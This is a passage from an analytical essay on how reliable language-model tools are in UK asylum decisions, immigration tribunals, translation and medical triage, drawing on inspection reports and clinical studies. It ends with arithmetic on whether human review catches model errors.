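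The 6% rate of wrong outcomes is probably too low, because it comes from colleagues who review files and can't see what an applicant would have said if the interviewer had asked. The Home Office's casework team looked at 47 decisions to grant asylum and found that 37 were likely to be incorrect because they had too little evidence behind them. Of the refusals that the Home Office withdrew before an appeal hearing in 2024, 74% were withdrawn because the decision was wrong or partly flawed. Both checks were limited, and the second covered only refusals that a review unit had already picked out. The poor record on grants also matters for approve-only automation, which a later section discusses.

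If a wrong decision is weighted at 100 and a referral at 2, as earlier, a human error rate of 6% lowers the threshold for letting a model decide from 98% to 92%. If caseworkers are wrong 20% of the time, the threshold falls to 78%. But we also need to know the model's accuracy, which we can't infer from a 15% or 22% failure rate for summaries. A claim can succeed despite a bad summary, just as 40% of the reviewed decisions were unsatisfactory but reached the right outcome.

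Consistency might be a model's greatest advantage. Verfassungsblog reports that scholars have called asylum systems a "refugee roulette" because the outcome seems to depend so much on who handles the claim. It suggests that AI support could reduce this arbitrariness by spotting patterns that no single caseworker can see, but warns that a system trained on past decisions can copy their biases.

Many of the problems Tuckett describes arise before anyone writes a summary. The Home Office recruited more than 800 decision-makers in 2023 without testing them for the skills the job required. Between April 2024 and May 2025, 882 decision-makers left, typically after about 11 months in the role. Since 2023, caseworkers have had about two hours for an interview, with limited extensions, and more than three-quarters of those surveyed said this was not enough. Inspectors found interviewers asking applicants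 to keep their answers short and failing to explore important facts. Nearly 18% of interviews completed between October 2024 and June 2025 needed a further interview, compared with 2.1% at the time of the 2021 inspection. A better model won't help with this, because it can only summarise what the interview covered.

The backlog is the best reason to use the tools anyway. The Asylum Information Database's *Regular procedure* reports that 64,426 claims were awaiting an initial decision in 2025, 33,595 of them for more than six months. If the two tools together really save an hour per case, caseworkers could spend that hour on a longer interview, and decisions might become faster and better. But managers may ask for more decisions instead. They raised productivity targets in July 2025, when no main unit was meeting its quality target, and 84% of the decision-makers surveyed said that senior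 managers prioritised quantity.

Rushing first decisions has also moved part of the queue to appeals. As the number of people waiting for a first decision fell, the number waiting for an appeal grew. Tuckett reports that new asylum appeals rose from about 8,000 in 2022–23 to well over 29,000 in 2023–24. He did not establish how many of these resulted from poor decisions.

Inspectors found that some caseworkers had inappropriately used Copilot and ChatGPT, which the Home Office did not allow, in decision letters and interviews. Managers said they had dealt with these instances. In the inspectors' survey of 252 decision-makers, 95 had used the official search tool and 38 had used an AI tool other than the two official ones. The survey doesn't show how many of the 38 broke the rules. Still, banning a chatbot evidently doesn't stop staff from using it when they have little training and a target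 to meet.

About half of the 138 decision-makers who rated the accuracy of AI tools agreed that the tools gave accurate and relevant information, and 14% disagreed. The inspectors found that the official search tool varied in effectiveness and reliability.

### A missing policy note and the wrong job

An error about conditions in an asylum seeker's home country can do as much harm as an error about the asylum seeker. Human Trafficking Search's *UK Home Office used “AI-hallucinated” evidence to deny asylum* describes a Moroccan woman who fled with her child after a forced child marriage and extreme violence. She feared that her husband, a powerful man with a criminal conviction, would kill her if she returned. The Home Office refused her claim, citing a country policy note. According to The Law Platform's *UK judge questions Home Office's alleged AI use*, the refusal letter dated the note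 July 2021 and relied on it to argue that Morocco offered women in her position enough protection.

The first judge to hear her appeal relied on the note and ruled against her, although nobody could find it. When she appealed again, a judge concluded that the note did not exist and asked whether the Home Office had used AI.

AI may not have caused the error, since a tired official can also misremember a title and date. But the error resembles the fictitious precedents in the family cases, and it got just as far. Policy notes are public, so either the caseworker or the first judge could have found the error by trying to open the cited note. The caseworker would have avoided the mistake by following the rule that users of the search tool must go to the full note.

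In 2026, Canada's immigration department refused Kémy Adé's application for residence because of job duties that were not hers. The refusal letter stated that an officer had verified the AI-generated content.

A model may have invented the duties, or somebody may have mixed up two files. Either way, comparing the letter with the application should have exposed the mistake. Perhaps the officer didn't compare them, or read the letter only to see whether it sounded reasonable. A description of the wrong job can sound reasonable to someone who isn't checking it against the application. A statement of verification means little unless the department records which documents the officer compared.

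Adé could at least recognise the error, because the letter listed the duties. If a summary had misdescribed her job and the letter had stated only that her experience was insufficient, she might never have known why she lost. An asylum seeker would be in the same position if a summary left out a second visit by armed men and the refusal letter stated only that the account was inconsistent.

### Copilot in the immigration tribunals

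An appeal against a Home Office refusal may now involve a second language model. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that UK immigration judges have been trained in a restricted version of Copilot and officially approved to use it when preparing hearings and writing decisions. They face a record backlog of 104,400 asylum appeals, nearly twice the number a year earlier, and must deliver each decision within two weeks of the hearing.

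Judges may ask Copilot to outline a case, index and summarise the documents, build a timeline and list the issues in dispute. Copilot can then insert those issues into a template for the decision. Judges must not use it for analysis, and they remain solely responsible for their judgments. HM Courts and Tribunals Service describes a narrower role, saying that the tool focuses on transcribing decisions that judges dictate and doesn't help to weigh evidence or arguments.

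Listing the disputed issues is hard to separate from analysis. In AM's case, the tribunal erred by treating credibility as the only issue and never deciding whether the cousin had come with armed men. The Court of Appeal said the judge would have done better to ask the lawyers which specific facts were in dispute. If Copilot's list for a case like hers contained only "credibility", a busy judge might make the same mistake. The lawyers could correct the list if they saw it before the hearing.

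But Copilot might also have saved AM from a second appeal. Judges may use it to check a draft decision against summaries of the evidence and submissions for anything they have missed. The tribunal in AM's case had not resolved the central facts and had barely dealt with her husband's first-hand evidence. A model could plausibly have flagged both gaps in a few seconds. This use is safer than drafting, because a false alarm takes the judge only a few minutes to rule out, and an omission that the model misses would have been there anyway. The main danger is that a judge treats a check that finds nothing as proof that the decision is complete.

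The tribunal's summaries can also repeat the Home Office's errors. If a refusal letter wrongly describes an applicant's account as inconsistent, Copilot may list "inconsistencies in the account" among the disputed issues, and only the interview transcript would show that the account was consistent.

The tribunals have been stricter about AI in lawyers' work. Mondaq's *Upper Tribunal Observes That Uploading Confidential Documents Into Open-source AI Tools Waives* describes a judgment criticising lawyers in two cases. The Upper Tribunal, which hears further appeals, said that uploading confidential papers to a public tool such as ChatGPT breaches client confidentiality, but that lawyers can use a closed tool such as Copilot for summarising without that risk. A closed tool can still produce an inaccurate summary, for example by omitting a second visit by armed men from an asylum seeker's account.

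Lawyers who apply to the Upper Tribunal for judicial review must now sign a statement confirming that every authority they cite exists, can be found using the citation, and supports their point. The same checks would catch a nonexistent policy note in a refusal letter, but the rule does not apply to Home Office decisions.

### When the account is also a translation

Many applicants tell their story in a language the caseworker doesn't speak. In BusinessLIVE's *Lost in translation* (2023), the founder of a translators' collective that had worked on more than 13,000 US asylum applications said translation apps had turned names into months, changed time frames and mixed up pronouns. One of its translators estimated that machine translation had caused problems in 40% of the Afghan cases he handled. Techdirt's *How Refugee Applications Are Being Lost In (Machine) Translation* describes an Afghan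 claim in which "I" became "we", a change that could determine whether the applicant got asylum.

A pronoun changed in translation can make an applicant seem to contradict herself. If she said "I was at home" and the translation has "we were at home", an official will ask why she later said she was alone.

These examples are old, and the 40% is one translator's estimate from the cases that reached him. Translation software has since improved, so the examples and the estimate are more useful for identifying kinds of error than for judging how often errors happen now. Developers still have far less text to train on in some languages than in English, so a test in French or Spanish is poor evidence of how well a system will handle a regional dialect of Dari.

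Human interpreters also make mistakes, and an applicant who can't get an interpreter may have no better option than a translation app. Someone who needs to know where to send a form can probably rely on machine translation, because people will usually notice a mistake and can easily fix it. Relying on it for an applicant's account of why they fled is riskier, because the applicant can't read the English version and the caseworker can't understand the original, so neither is likely to notice a mistake.

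Summarising a translated interview adds another chance to lose a detail. If the translation, the transcript, the summary and the decision letter each independently preserve a given fact 95% of the time, the fact will survive all four steps about 81% of the time. Reading the English transcript back to the applicant in their own language could catch mistakes in the first two steps, but not in a summary that the applicant never sees.

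## Medical diagnosis and triage

The case for relying on a language model is strongest in medicine. Researchers can often check a model's diagnoses, and models usually outperformed doctors in the main comparisons published in 2026.

### Models against doctors

In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026) ran 150 simulated primary-care consultations in Polish. Each doctor or model questioned the simulated patient, decided when to stop, and then gave a most likely diagnosis, a set of tests and an initial treatment. Eight doctors took part, three of them still in training. Other doctors rated the tests and treatments, and the researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 100.

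| | Most likely diagnosis correct | Choice of tests | Initial treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorina | 82.0% | 89.4 | 83.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 78.7% | 86.4 | 82.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0% | 90.3 | 86.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 70.7% | 80.5 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.7% | 72.1 | 62.9 |
| Doctors | 57.0% | 66.9 | 61.2 |

Most of the researchers work for the company behind Doctorina, a medical product that coordinates several language-model components, so there is reason to doubt its lead over the other systems. Their affiliation gives less reason to doubt that Claude and Kimi beat the doctors, although cases that happened to suit AI would have helped all five systems. The reviewers rated the doctors' choice of tests as poor or very poor in 21% of cases, compared with 5% for Claude Opus 5.

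Microsoft reported an even wider gap between doctors and its system, MAI-DxO, which simulates a panel of experts deciding what to ask or test next. According to *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 published case reports, while doctors managed 36.1%. On 325 emergency department cases, it scored 80.3% and the doctors 46.8%. Its tests would also have cost a third to a half as much as the doctors' tests. The case reports were highly unusual and confusing, so the doctors' score on them is a poor guide to their accuracy in everyday practice. *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) notes that the doctors on those cases were generalists working with textbooks and the internet, not specialists.

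Models also do well on the records of real emergency patients. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested an OpenAI reasoning model on such records. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that they graded its diagnoses at three points, starting with triage, the quick first assessment of how urgently someone needs care. The medical reference service epocrates reports that the model was right or nearly right at triage in 67.1% of 76 cases, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for doctors. The gap was widest at this stage, when the records contained the least information.

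In all these tests, the AI worked from information that someone had already written down about the patient. The Boston model read notes by staff who had seen the patient and decided what to record. In Microsoft's test, another AI agent looked up the answers to MAI-DxO's questions in existing records. Microsoft's Dominic King, a doctor, admitted that "no patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." A real patient may forget a symptom or mention the important one last. Mukundan and colleagues argue that evidence of accuracy justifies relying on a system only for the people, circumstances and ways of working that the evidence covers. By that standard, a chatbot that talks to patients needs to be tested with patients.

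### A hundred patients in Boston

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), which ran on Gemini 2.5 models, with 100 adults who had urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic. Up to five days before the appointment, AMIE asked patients by text chat about their symptoms and history, then summarised their answers so that they could correct any mistakes. It ended by suggesting possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor, who received the transcript and a summary before the visit.

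A supervising doctor watched every conversation live on a shared screen. The supervisor had to stop the chat if anyone seemed at risk of harm, if AMIE seriously distressed the patient, if its advice could cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. No supervisor stopped a chat, but three spoke to the patient during or after the chat. One checked some symptoms to rule out an emergency, one explained when to seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE's error of placing a past operation in the future.

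None of the 100 conversations had to be stopped, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that such conversations are safe. Even if 3% of them needed stopping, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no stops in 100. The clinic's staff had also screened out anyone who needed emergency care, and the study excluded patients with known pregnancies or mental health complaints. The study therefore shows very little about whether AMIE would recognise an emergency.

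Eight weeks later, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's suggestions used the medical records to establish a final diagnosis for the 98 patients who attended their appointments. AMIE's list of up to seven candidates included that diagnosis in 88 cases (90%). The diagnosis was among the first three in 73 cases and ranked first in 55 (56%). For 52 of the patients, no test had confirmed the final diagnosis, so AMIE's list was partly being compared with the opinion of a doctor who might have read it. Its accuracy was somewhat lower, though still high, for the 46 patients whose diagnosis a test had confirmed.

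Doctors who didn't know the source of each diagnosis and plan rated AMIE's work about as good and as safe as the clinic doctors'. They found the clinic doctors' plans more practical and more cost-effective. The clinic doctors had a considerable advantage, because they could examine the patient, open the medical record and read AMIE's transcript, while AMIE had only the chat.

AMIE's confidence rose during each conversation whether or not it was right, and was no higher for correct diagnoses than for wrong ones. A clinic therefore couldn't use that confidence to decide which patients AMIE should pass to a doctor. Brodeur and colleagues point out that doctors' confidence is an equally poor guide, but clinics don't normally use it to decide whether anyone else needs to see the patient.

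### Emergencies that ChatGPT Health missed

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health advice directly to the public, on 7 January 2026. Within weeks, OpenAI reported that about 40 million people a day were using it, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). Nobody supervises these conversations, and some users are having medical emergencies.

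In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health two days after its launch. They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. They ran each of these 60 cases in 16 variations, changing the patient's race and sex, whether the message included misleading reassurance or alarm, and whether the patient had trouble getting to care. For each of the 960 responses, ChatGPT Health had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department immediately.

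Half of the vignettes had a single correct answer. On those, ChatGPT Health was right 93% of the time when the patient needed a doctor within weeks and 77% when the patient needed one within 24 to 48 hours. It did much worse on the least and most urgent cases. It recommended seeing a doctor for 65% of the patients who could have stayed at home, and it under-triaged 33 of the 64 emergencies (52%), recommending a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours.

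In many of the missed emergencies, ChatGPT Health's answer identified the danger and then discounted it. One patient with asthma had used an inhaler four times without relief. ChatGPT Health described his raised carbon dioxide as "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but then cited his ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that it assesses a patient's present condition without considering how fast that condition could get worse. In 128 further answers about four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, it never under-triaged the patient. Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, said in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that the problem arose when a case had an "element of time".

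ChatGPT Health sometimes gave worse advice when it had more information. All 64 of its answers to emergency cases concerned either asthma or diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin causes acid to build up in the blood. Without blood test results, it sent every ketoacidosis patient to the emergency department. When the vignette included results showing an early stage of the condition, it recommended care that was not urgent enough in 5 of 16 answers.

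One vignette described a patient who had suicidal thoughts and a method in mind. A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 answers when the vignette gave only his symptoms, but in none when it added normal blood test results, which have no bearing on suicide risk. Across 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared more reliably for patients who had not thought of a method than for those who had.

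Misleading reassurance, such as a friend saying it was nothing serious, also affected the advice. In borderline cases, where two levels of urgency were acceptable, such statements raised the share of changed answers from 3% to 13%. Nearly all the changed answers were still acceptable.

### Did the format create the errors?

The 52% error rate is less precise than it sounds because the 64 answers cover only two illnesses, and asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. An OpenAI spokesperson told OPB that the test did not represent how people use ChatGPT. Healthcare Brew (2026) quotes an OpenAI release saying that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment", though that disclaimer does little to protect someone who uses the tool to decide whether to call an ambulance.

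Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined the objection about realistic use. The original test made the model choose a letter from A to D, told it to rely only on the message and did not let it ask questions. They gave the basic version of all 60 vignettes to six general models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and varied both the wording and the form of the answer. These were the under-triage rates on the same four emergency vignettes:

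| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, under the original rules | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter | 21% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |

Two language models converted the free-text answers to letters, and much of the difference arose at that step. For the ketoacidosis patient without blood tests, a typical answer was to check glucose and ketones now, see someone today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't measure them. The scoring models usually classed this as "within 24 to 48 hours", so it counted as under-triage. A doctor who reviewed a sample of answers considered this kind of advice safe. The doctor also disagreed with the original test's judgement that the asthma patient needed the emergency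 department at once, and most of the errors in that test depend on that judgement.

The 52% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies. ChatGPT Health under-triaged only one of the four emergency vignettes in their basic versions, so the researchers consider 25% the fairer comparison with their own results. They couldn't retest ChatGPT Health because it wasn't available in their region.

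The results are less reassuring about what patients will do. About 60% of the free-text answers made going to hospital depend on something the patient still had to check or report. A doctor on the phone would wait for a ketone reading, for example, but someone alone with a chatbot may not own a meter, or may remember "see someone today" and forget the rest.

Newer models still under-triage some high-risk cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested models on respiratory questions. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk cases (8%), Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged 8 (16%), and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 11 (22%).

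The danger of such a rate depends on how many users have an emergency. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 people who ask about symptoms have one, and that the model tells 8% of them, or 4 people, to wait. If it also tells the other 950 to wait, someone told to wait has about a 0.4% chance of having an emergency. If the model instead misses 52% of emergencies, the chance is 2.7%. Only the second figure exceeds the 2% limit in the earlier example. Both figures would rise if people used the chatbot mainly when they were already badly ill.

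### What people do with the advice

A patient may also fail to benefit from a chatbot that can give the right answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Participants read medical scenarios, named the conditions that might explain them and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

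When given the full scenario directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time, but people using those models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The group without a model had 1.76 times higher odds of naming one, which implies that it succeeded a little under half the time. Model users were also no better than that group at choosing what to do. Across all the groups, only 43% of these choices were correct, and people tended to underestimate the urgency.

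People often left out details that the models needed. Of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, 16 began with a message that gave only part of the relevant information, and in 9 of those the user never added more. As a result, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of conversations.

The larger loss came afterwards, between the model's suggestions and the user's answer. The models proposed an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only about a third were correct. The users' final lists were hardly more accurate, so people apparently couldn't tell the good suggestions from the bad ones.

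Small differences in wording could also be dangerous. Two people sent the model similar messages describing symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding around the brain. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other received advice to lie down in a dark room.

The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all now old. OpenAI told OPB that an earlier study, apparently this one, used a version of ChatGPT whose problems it has since partly corrected. Current models probably ask better questions, which would help with the missing details. It's less clear that a better model would help people choose between its suggestions, unless it also gave fewer and clearer ones.

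Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models playing the patients. The simulated patients did better than the real ones, and their results only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find difficult. This is a reason to be cautious about the Polish consultations, which also used simulated patients.

Letting the model lead the interview may fix part of the problem. In *SymptomAI* (2026), 13,917 Fitbit app users described their symptoms to one of five AI agents. For the 517 people who later reported a clinician's diagnosis, the agents' lists of possible diagnoses were significantly more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations (odds ratio 2.56). A complete interview by the agent also worked better than a conversation steered by the user, which is how most people use a chatbot. However, the clinicians couldn't ask their own questions, and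 the study relied on users to report their diagnoses correctly.

### Which steps a model can take over

A single accuracy figure combines performance on several tasks. When a woman has a severe headache, someone has to find out how it started, think of the possible causes, choose the tests, rule out bleeding around the brain, and tell her what to do. Doing one of these well doesn't guarantee doing another well. In 23 of the Polish cases, Doctorina named the right diagnosis but its tests or treatment fell short of "good", while in 14 it named the wrong diagnosis but still chose good tests and treatment.

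*Taking the history* is the step with the best evidence from real patients. Reviewing doctors objected to very few gaps in AMIE's interviews, and doctors at the clinic said the transcripts let them spend the visit verifying information instead of gathering it. A model also has time to ask whether the woman's headache came on within seconds, which a rushed doctor might forget, but it can't feel whether her neck is stiff. If the doctor reads the transcript and can ask more questions, a clinic can reasonably leave the first interview to a model. That condition often wasn't met in Boston, where doctors reported in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned that they hadn't had a chance to read the transcript or summary.

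*Listing candidate diagnoses* is also a good job for a model, as long as nobody treats the first one as the answer. AMIE's list contained the final diagnosis 90% of the time, but its first choice was right only 56% of the time. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (Toma and Yusupov, 2026) cites research in which models were worse at listing candidates from incomplete information than at naming a final diagnosis. In the Boston emergency cases, however, the model's lead over doctors was greatest when information was scarcest. The two findings are compatible if missing information hurts doctors' performance more than models'.

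The evidence on *choosing tests* is less settled. Claude Opus 5 scored far above the doctors in the Polish simulation, and MAI-DxO's tests were cheaper. But with real patients, AMIE's plans were less practical and worse value than the doctors', perhaps because it had less information about each patient and had to allow for more possibilities. A model can suggest tests for a doctor to order, but the evidence doesn't yet support letting it order them alone.

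Interpreting a scan is a separate skill from interpreting text. Toma and Yusupov describe a test in which five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, read a scan of a patient's head. One model mistook a stroke caused by a blocked vessel for a bleed and placed it on the wrong side. The difference matters because a drug that dissolves a clot can make a bleed much worse. This was a single scan, but it shows why a hospital should not assume that a model that does well with text can also read images.

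The evidence is weakest for using models to rule out dangerous conditions. AMIE's study excluded emergencies, tests of ChatGPT Health and its successors found that they missed some dangerous cases, and the studies of written cases mostly counted correct diagnoses rather than missed fatal ones. A model that flags a possible bleed can safely tell the patient to go to hospital, but it should not decide alone that a patient can stay at home.

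People make many triage errors too. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, nurses gave children in an emergency department the same urgency rating as doctors in 53.1% of cases, while ChatGPT-4o matched the doctors in 76.1% and Grok 3 in 47.0%. This strongly supports using a good model as a second check that can move a patient up the queue. Microsoft and Beth Israel Deaconess plan to test MAI-DxO on triage in emergency waiting rooms, where its misses would be easier to count.

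*Telling the patient* includes some easy tasks. Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, considers chatbots helpful for explaining medical jargon, summarising test results and preparing questions for a doctor. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), clinicians rated 93.7% of sessions with a visit-preparation agent positively for medical safety at every step. The remaining sessions matter less when the patient is about to see a doctor. Bean and colleagues' results suggest that when patients are told they have a serious illness, or that a symptom is harmless, a person should check what they understood and intend to do.

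### When the alternative is no doctor

The comparison so far has been with an available doctor, but many people would otherwise rely on a relative's advice, a web search or nothing. For them, the human error rate in the earlier formula is their own, and the people in Bean and colleagues' study chose the wrong course of action more than half the time. Given the full scenario, the models chose correctly 56% of the time. A community health worker who collected the details and typed them in might therefore do better with a model than without one, even if a patient using it alone would not.

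Models seem to help most where expertise is scarce. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 28 doctors to diagnose rare blood diseases before and after seeing a model's ten suggestions. The suggestions made less experienced doctors significantly more accurate but did not significantly help specialists. Misleading lists sometimes made doctors less accurate. The best model, now an old one, listed the right disease for 70.3% of patients. In *Performance evaluation of large language models*, a study of 154 emergency patients at another Chinese hospital, junior doctors were right 77.5% of the time, while three older models scored between 86% and 90%.

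Both studies took place in large teaching hospitals, so they are only indirect evidence about places with few doctors. Yu and colleagues gave the models admission records that included descriptions of scans and tissue samples, which a village clinic can't produce. The models also did worst on four diseases whose records contained fewer terms that pointed to the diagnosis, and most of these diseases had fewer publications about them. The models could do poorly for the same reasons on a disease that is common in a poor region but rarely studied.

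The Boston study excluded many of the people who have the most trouble getting care. Patients had to speak English, already belong to the clinic and own a computer, because the supervision didn't work on a phone. Even among those who enrolled, about 7% couldn't finish because of technical problems with their devices. Language can matter as well. Nkansah and colleagues cite a study in which some models handled the same medical cases worse in Polish than in English, and Polish has far more written text than many languages spoken where doctors are scarce.

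Distance also changes which advice is best. If the nearest hospital is a day's journey away and the trip costs a week's wages, a false alarm does much more harm than wasting an evening. If the harm of a referral is set at 10 instead of 2, and the harm of a missed emergency stays at 100, it would make sense for a model to advise staying at home when the risk of an emergency is below 10%, rather than 2%. This may be the right advice for a patient who faces that journey today, but it is a dangerous way for a health ministry to set policy, because the formula allows more missed emergencies where roads and clinics are worse.

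A ministry could avoid some of that danger by using the model to decide who gets a phone call from a nurse or a seat in the one available vehicle, and by paying for the journey when the model raises an alarm. In Boston, doctors could look up what had happened to each patient eight weeks later, but where there is no clinic, there may be no record of a patient who followed the model's advice and died. The ministry would therefore also need to contact a random sample of the people who received advice from the model to stay at home.

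## Whether human reviewers catch the model's errors

Most of the safeguards described so far depend on a person reading the model's output and correcting it. Police officers sign AI-drafted reports, caseworkers compare summaries with transcripts, and doctors check a chatbot's suggestions. Whether review makes decisions more accurate depends on how many of the model's errors reviewers catch and how often they replace a right answer with a wrong one.

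### When review adds more errors than it removes

Suppose a model is wrong at rate *e*. A reviewer corrects a share *d* of its errors and wrongly overturns a share *f* of its correct outputs. The error rate after review is

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

The first term is the model's errors that the reviewer doesn't correct, and the second is the errors the reviewer introduces. With *d* = 60% and *f* = 2%, a reviewer checking 1,000 cases from a model with a 10% error rate corrects 60 of its 100 errors but wrongly changes 18 of the 900 correct outputs, which leaves 58 wrong decisions, or 5.8%. If a better model makes only 20 errors, the reviewer corrects 12 but wrongly changes about 20 of the 980 correct outputs, so the error rate rises from 2% to about 2.8%.

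Review reduces the number of errors only if *e* is greater than *f*/(*d* + *f*), which is 3.2% here. Review therefore becomes harder to defend on accuracy alone as the model improves.

Review may still be worthwhile if the errors it prevents are worse than the ones it causes. If each of the model's errors does 100 units of harm, reviewing the better model reduces the total harm as long as each wrongful overturn does less than about 61 units. An asylum office could meet that condition by letting reviewers change refusals into grants but not the reverse, because each wrongful overturn would then be a wrongful grant, which does 10 units of harm in the earlier example. But review also takes time. If the time spent checking a case counts as 2 units of harm, like a referral in the earlier example, then checking 1,000 cases does as much harm as all 20 of the model's errors.

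Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, expect that AI alone will soon do better than both doctors and doctors working with AI at tasks such as diagnosis and choosing tests. They base this partly on a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). The meta-analysis found that combining people with AI improved results where people were better than the AI, but produced worse results than the AI alone where the AI was better.

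One reason is that people often reject good advice from a machine, which raises *f*. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors and AI, describes a trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, doctors without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Two of the essay's four authors have a financial interest in medical AI, and the essay concedes that most of its evidence comes from simulated cases. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji replies that doing well on a measurable task doesn't guarantee better care. In a trial at Kenyan clinics, an LLM improved the written records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, said that performing a diagnostic test isn't the same as practising medicine (*Doctors argue their role in the age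 of AI*, Axios, 2026). These are good reasons to doubt that *e* is as low with real patients as in simulations, though the arithmetic still applies if it is.

The best evidence that doctors and AI can work well together comes from breast screening, where the AI is image-reading software rather than a language model. Sánchez reports a Swedish trial of 105,934 women in which radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual double reading, and did 44% less reading. Radiologists took part in both arms of the trial, so it doesn't show whether they improved on the software alone.

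Both *d* and *f* can also change as a model improves. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that when the items people were looking for were rare, they missed more of them but also raised fewer false alarms. If a drop in the model's error rate to 2% lowers *d* to 40% and *f* to 1%, the error rate after review is about 2.2%, so review still adds slightly more errors than it removes. Adding reviewers doesn't always help. Pooling several people's answers usually reduced errors in the paper's experiments, but when targets were rare and each person missed more than half of them, pooling increased the share missed.

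### How many errors reviewers catch

A catch rate of 60% may be too high. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* describes an experiment by Biro and colleagues, who gave 20 primary care doctors 18 messages from fictitious patients, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to deal with the errors adequately, so only about a quarter to a third caught them. All but one doctor sent at least one faulty reply, according to Medical Economics. If the catch rate *d* is 30% and *f* is still 2%, review improves accuracy only when the model is wrong more than about 6% of the time.

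Few studies measure both the share of errors that reviewers catch (*d*) and the share of correct outputs they wrongly object to (*f*). In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They objected to 44% of the errors the researchers had planted and to 10% of the correct ratings. If every objection had changed the result, review would have reduced the number of errors only if the system was wrong more than 18.5% of the time. Rating a lesson is partly subjective, so the rate of mistaken objections would probably be lower than 10% for a task like checking a date against a transcript.

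*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) notes that the doctors in Biro and colleagues' experiment caught invented and missing details at about the same rate. It found a much larger gap for language models when it tested eight ways of having a model check AI-written clinical notes against transcripts of the consultations. The model was fairly good at spotting added or altered content, but on omissions, which nothing in the note points to, it scored between 0.50 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

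The model did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The best version caught only 37% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6% of the complete ones, though a false alarm does little harm if a person then checks the record. The same method might help a human reviewer. Nothing in the summary of Leo's file would make a judge think of a blood test, but a judge who had already listed the main facts in the file would notice that the test was missing.

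### What wrong advice does to doctors

Automation bias is older than language models. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. Of the 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong. Sánchez reports that when the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists were right 19.8% of the time, the moderately experienced 24.8% and the most experienced 45.5%.

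In the randomised trial mentioned earlier, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (NEJM AI, 2026), Qazi and colleagues tested whether training protects doctors from a language model's errors. The 44 doctors worked in Pakistan and had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for one group and inserted errors into three of the six for the other.

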